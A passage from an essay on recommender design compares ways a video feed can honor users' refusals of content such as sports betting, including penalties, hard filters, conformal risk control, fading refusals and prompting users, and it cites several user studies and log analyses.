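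This rule risks showing people what they refused because they find it hard to resist. Raising w reduces that risk but can also push down content the viewer never refused, such as football. Football highlights with a predicted engagement of 0.8 might have a match of 0.2 with sports betting. They lose 0.1 points at w = 0.5 and still rank above cooking, but at w = 5 they lose a full point and fall far below it.

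### A hard filter within the stated scope

A hard filter has three steps:

1. Check whether each candidate video falls within the scope of the refusal.
2. Remove those that do, whatever their predicted engagement.
3. Score the rest.

For a blocked account, the first step is a simple lookup. For a blocked topic, the system has to recognize what each video is about, and it will miss some videos on the topic and wrongly flag others.

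Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, measured such mistakes for a browser extension they built for YouTube Shorts. A user names a topic and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". One AI model describes each upcoming video from its title, other text and three still images, and another turns the topic into a short list of subtopics. The extension then measures how similar the description is to the subtopics. Participants judged 408 pairs of topics and videos, of which 92 were real matches. At the setting that best balanced missed matches against false ones, the method found 59% of the real matches, and 79% of the videos it picked out were correct.

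With the same mix of videos, a filter this accurate would let through 41 of every 100 betting videos and wrongly remove about 15 others. The most accurate version in the tests used the topic's name and two example videos, without the list of subtopics. It found 69% of the matches, and 94% of its picks were correct. Broad topics were harder, because a model asked to expand "lifestyle" included subjects ranging from healthy eating to sleep. Sports betting is narrower and may be easier to recognize.

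A higher threshold for removal would hide fewer unrelated videos but let more betting content through. The filter can therefore apply a refusal too broadly or too narrowly, even though it never lets engagement outweigh a refusal it has detected.

### A limit on the rate of unwanted videos

De Toni and colleagues, who analyzed the Kuaishou logs, propose capping the share of unwanted videos. The user picks a limit, α, such as 2% of recommendations. The system scores every candidate and drops those below a threshold, λ. A higher threshold drops more videos, so the aim is to find the lowest threshold that meets the limit.

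To find it, engineers set aside the records of n users, including which videos each of them flagged. For each threshold, they calculate R(λ), the average share of these users' recommendations that they would have flagged. They then choose the lowest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The term 1/(n + 1) is a safety margin, equivalent to adding one user who rejects every recommendation. With a limit of 2% and records from 999 users, the average share of flagged videos can be at most about 1.9%. With records from 49 users, it must be zero, and with fewer than 49, no threshold qualifies.

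This technique, called conformal risk control, guarantees that the expected share of unwanted videos for a new user is at most α, whichever ranking model the platform uses. The guarantee requires that new users resemble those in the records, in that the order in which people appear doesn't affect the probabilities, and that raising the threshold never increases the share of unwanted videos. De Toni and colleagues also assume that what people don't want stays the same over time.

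The guarantee concerns an average across users, so a 2% limit would hold even if one user in ten found four of their 20 recommendations unwanted and the other nine found none. The betting viewer could be that one user. "Unwanted" here means that the user would flag the video, so the limit doesn't protect against videos that people dislike but never flag.

Dropping low-scoring videos can empty the feed. De Toni and colleagues give an example with four videos, one with a score of 5 and three with a score of 1. If the user doesn't want the top one, a threshold high enough to remove it also removes the other three. A feed that scores videos by expected watch time would have this problem if a user refused betting videos but was predicted to watch them longer than cooking videos, because it would drop the cooking videos first. Engineers can partly avoid this by filtering on the predicted chance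 that the user won't flag a video, and using watch time only to rank what remains.

De Toni and colleagues also fill the gaps with videos the user has already watched for long enough and not flagged. They assume that the user won't flag these on a second viewing. This is risky for the betting viewer, who may have watched hundreds of betting videos before first pressing the button. The method would treat all of those as safe replacements.

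The method was tested on records of 5,657 Kuaishou users, 117,695 videos and more than 3 million viewings, with 20 recommendations per user. It met or exceeded every target for reducing unwanted recommendations with four models for scoring the videos. Removing videos without replacing them often went further than necessary and sharply lowered the quality of the ranking. Adding replacements preserved more of that quality, but the limit on unwanted recommendations did not hold when any unflagged video could be a replacement, including ones the user had skipped immediately. Requiring some watch time fixed this. Eliminating unwanted videos altogether meant removing or replacing the entire list.

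Two of the scoring models learned from flags as well as positive feedback but needed more replacements than the two that ignored flags, probably because flags were rare. Users who flagged a lot also pushed up the single threshold, so those who flagged little lost more videos than their own limit required. De Toni and colleagues suggest a personal threshold for anyone with enough data. All of these results come from past records, and nobody has yet used a feed that works this way.

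A rate limit permits some of what people have refused. At 2%, someone who sees 200 videos a day could see four unwanted ones. That may not matter to someone bored with a dance trend, but it does matter to someone trying to stop gambling. The share of recommendations that are unwanted can also understate their effect. On a page of 20 thumbnails, the only betting video may be the one the viewer opens, as in Anwar and colleagues' model of temptation.

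### A refusal that fades

A platform could instead let the penalty shrink over time:

penalty after t days = starting penalty × 0.5^(t/h).

The penalty for a refusal halves every h days. With a starting penalty of 1.2 and h = 30, a betting video that leads a cooking video by 0.3 points in predicted engagement returns to the top after 60 days. If continued watching widens that lead to 0.6 points, the betting video returns after 30 days. Twitter's old penalty on refused authors also faded over time.

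Letting refusals fade over time suits those that have a natural end, such as a refusal of spoilers before a film comes out. It also spares people from having to remember and cancel old refusals. But it risks treating the passage of time as a change of mind. Someone who has given up betting and refused betting videos might find them back in their feed two months later, even though they did nothing to invite them.

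A refusal based on a lasting wish, such as giving up betting, should fade very slowly, if at all. To find out which refusals are meant to last, the platform could offer a choice of "for a month" or "until I change this". Users would also find an expiry date they chose much easier to understand than a hidden penalty that shrinks over time.

### A question when the signals conflict

For the betting viewer, asking could work as follows:

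1. Keep betting videos out of the feed.
2. If the viewer repeatedly looks for them elsewhere, such as through search, ask whether the refusal still applies.
3. Bring them back only if the viewer says yes. If there is no answer, leave the refusal in place and wait before asking again.

Compass is a partial test of this approach. It removes videos that clearly match an Avoid topic. If a match is uncertain, it is designed to ask the user. It also checks for conflicting signals. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it suggests adding video games to the Avoid topics. For topics the user wants more of, it searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's algorithm recommends more like them.

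Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people and a simpler version to seven others for ten days. The simpler version also filtered out Avoid topics, but users had to open a separate page to change anything. People with Compass adjusted their existing preferences 11.5 times on average, while the other group made one adjustment in total. One of the seven forgot the system existed. Videos on topics people wanted made up 49% of what the Compass group watched, compared with 20% for the others.

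The results for refusals are much weaker. By the researchers' measure, 6.5% of the videos people watched with Compass matched a topic they wanted to avoid, compared with 19% in the other group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with so few participants. Questions about uncertain Avoid matches can't explain the difference, because Compass never displayed such a question during the study. Participants set few Avoid topics, and the researchers think their conditions for displaying a question were too strict.

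People did sometimes answer other questions, giving usable feedback on 34% of prompts about uncertain See More matches but only 9% of prompts about confident ones. It therefore seems best to ask only when the system's confidence is low. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) instead interviews people about what they want before building a feed. An interview can establish the scope of a refusal at the start, but it can't detect a later change of mind.

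Asking people whether to lift a refusal risks wearing them down until they agree, and it makes scrolling a little less easy. A careless yes could also undo a refusal that the person still wants.

### What would each mistake cost?

A platform can fail to apply a refusal that covers a video, or apply one that doesn't cover it. The relative harm of these mistakes should affect how cautious the platform is. Let q be the probability that the refusal covers a particular video and still stands. Let A be the harm of showing the video if it does, and B the harm of hiding the video if it doesn't. Hiding it is better on average when

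q × A > (1 − q) × B,

which is the same as q > B/(A + B).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the platform should hide the video when q is above 50%. For someone trying to quit betting, seeing an offer of free bets might be 20 times as harmful as missing a match preview. The platform should then hide any video with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of falling under the refusal. That would remove a lot of football videos that have nothing to do with betting, but the person might well accept that loss.

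Here q is the chance that the refusal applies, not the chance that the viewer would enjoy the video, so the calculation works even if a refusal is an instruction.

When the scope of a refusal is clear, the calculation is almost unnecessary. If someone blocks an account, q is close to 1 for everything the account posts, and a filter is the obvious choice. If someone presses "Not interested" once on a betting video, q is high for that video but much lower for a video from another tipster. The platform could filter out the first video, lower the scores of similar ones and ask the user about the topic after a few more presses.

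Easy reversal reduces B, because a viewer who can find and cancel a refusal will lose little if it blocks too much. It reduces A less, because canceling a refusal can't undo an evening spent gambling. To make reversal practical, a platform could list each refusal with the number of videos it has removed. The viewer could then see that the filter was working without seeing the videos.

A refusal of tempting content can be too easy to reverse. A viewer could repeatedly cancel it in a weak moment and restore it the next morning. A platform could let people choose to delay cancellations until the next day, like the changes to time limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment.

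### Do people benefit when a system follows their ideals?

If people keep watching out of impulse, watching is poor evidence that a refusal no longer applies. That favors filtering out the refused content or asking the user about it, rather than giving the refusal a weight that enough watching can override. But people might then enjoy their feeds less. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*.

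The researchers first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models that predicted both ratings from how likely people said they were to read or save other articles. In the main study, 6,488 new participants rated 42 articles and then received a recommendation from another ten. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive the article the models predicted they would actually most want, the one they would ideally most want, or any of the ten. The table compares the first two methods for the 2,504 people for whom those methods would have recommended different articles.

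| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The system based on ideal preferences recommended personal finance tips more often, while the one based on actual preferences favored an article about a salacious paternity scandal. Someone comparing the two by clicks or enjoyment would choose the system based on actual preferences, but would choose the other if the measure were whether people felt better off.

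Each participant read only one article, the recommended one, and had to read it even if they had chosen not to. Khambatta and colleagues found that the main results didn't depend on whether people had chosen the article. Still, some participants may have said that finance tips improved their lives because that seemed like the right answer. The study also concerned what people would like to read more of, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals. If the results carry over, a platform that honors a user's refusal of tempting videos should expect lower engagement and some lost enjoyment, even if people end up happier with the service.

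The later field experiments don't settle the matter. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, but none of their feeds followed users' own ideals. Compass and CTRL-Rec let people state what they wanted, but their studies had only 15 and 19 participants. A large field experiment that treated some users' refusals as filters and others' as penalties would be far more informative.

### Can users decide how a platform reads them?

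Users could also choose in advance how the system should interpret their behavior. One setting might be "When I refuse a topic, ignore what I watch about it", and another "If I start watching it again, assume I've changed my mind". The relapses that Kaplan and colleagues found on TikTok would be failures under the first setting but correct results under the second.

Carroll and colleagues note that platforms could let users choose how much weight their requests get relative to engagement. They also discuss conditional requests, such as no political content after 8 p.m. A similar condition could apply to engagement signals, so that nothing a person watched after midnight affected the next day's feed. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes a video app with a Focus version, meant to support whatever the user came to do, and an Explore version full of distractions. If people chose Focus to learn a recipe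 and then drifted into betting videos, the platform would have good reason not to treat betting as a new interest.

Bernheim and Rangel's argument about choices over choices implies that a user's choice of such a setting isn't automatically wiser than their choice of what to watch. The setting is still useful because it establishes in advance what watching will mean. A bidder and an auctioneer can agree beforehand that raising a pen counts as a bid, so that neither has to wonder later what the gesture meant. Similarly, a viewer can establish that watching a betting video doesn't count as asking for more.

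Ashton and Franklin would go further and let people approve changes to their tastes. They suggest that if a recommender could predict how a video would affect someone's preferences, it should ask before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about what a film contains. They also warn that a recommender could first change what people want their preferences to be, and then change their tastes with apparent permission. A platform that earns money from watch time has a reason to steer people toward "assume I've changed my mind", so it shouldn't make that the default or keep suggesting it.

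### Do strict filters hide too much?

People often can't say exactly what they like. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) therefore argues against replacing behavior with stated preferences and recommends using both. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, news readers' stated profiles gave, on average, only 14% of the weight to the category they clicked most. A feed that filtered out everything missing from those profiles would have hidden many stories they wanted to read.

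A filter based on refusals hides much less, because it leaves everything the viewer hasn't refused to the usual ranking. Viewers can know that they want betting removed without having to explain their taste in videos.

But a filter can prevent a platform from discovering that someone's interests have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. It learned this only after it promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed, which it did between 1 and 5 a.m. In a randomized experiment, the clips increased late-night use by 14.75%, and total use was still higher weeks after the campaign ended.

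Refused videos could be hidden from the system's view in the same way. But the platform had only guessed that its users didn't care for celebrities, whereas the betting viewer told TikTok to stop. Showing a few videos is a reasonable way to test a guess, but doing so after a refusal means ignoring the refusal to find out whether it still applies. TikTok can find out whether the viewer has changed their mind by asking, without showing any betting videos.

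YouTube's worry about echo chambers is another objection to strict filters. Kim and colleagues found little sign of echo chambers when young adults arranged their own news feeds. The feeds had about as much content from the other political side as before, and participants said they wanted a range of views. The study had only 20 participants, though, and arranging a feed is different from refusing part of it. Someone determined to avoid an opposing view could do so with a strict filter.

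### Do repeated questions wear refusals down?

People can easily tire of questions. Compass users swiped past 72% of its prompts without responding. They rejected its suggestions less often as the study went on, which Barua and colleagues take as a sign that the suggestions were getting more accurate. But the share of prompts they swiped past rose, though not significantly, so some participants may just have been losing interest.

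Even a small chance of a careless yes adds up. If a viewer who still wants the refusal has a 5% chance of pressing yes each time, weekly questions will undo the refusal within a year with a probability of

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%.

If the platform asks once every four months, the minimum wait that the Council of the EU supports for cookie requests, the probability over a year falls to about 14%. It would be lower if the platform asked only after the viewer had searched for betting videos several times, and if each question included the option "Don't ask again". A swipe should leave the refusal in place, because otherwise most people would lose their refusals by scrolling.

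The question can also distort the data. Luo and colleagues conclude that messages to users can act as training signals for the recommender, even when the platform sends them to reduce use. If TikTok displayed a question about betting over a clip of a winning bet, the seconds spent reading it could count as interest in the clip. TikTok should ask in plain text and exclude the time spent answering from its engagement data.
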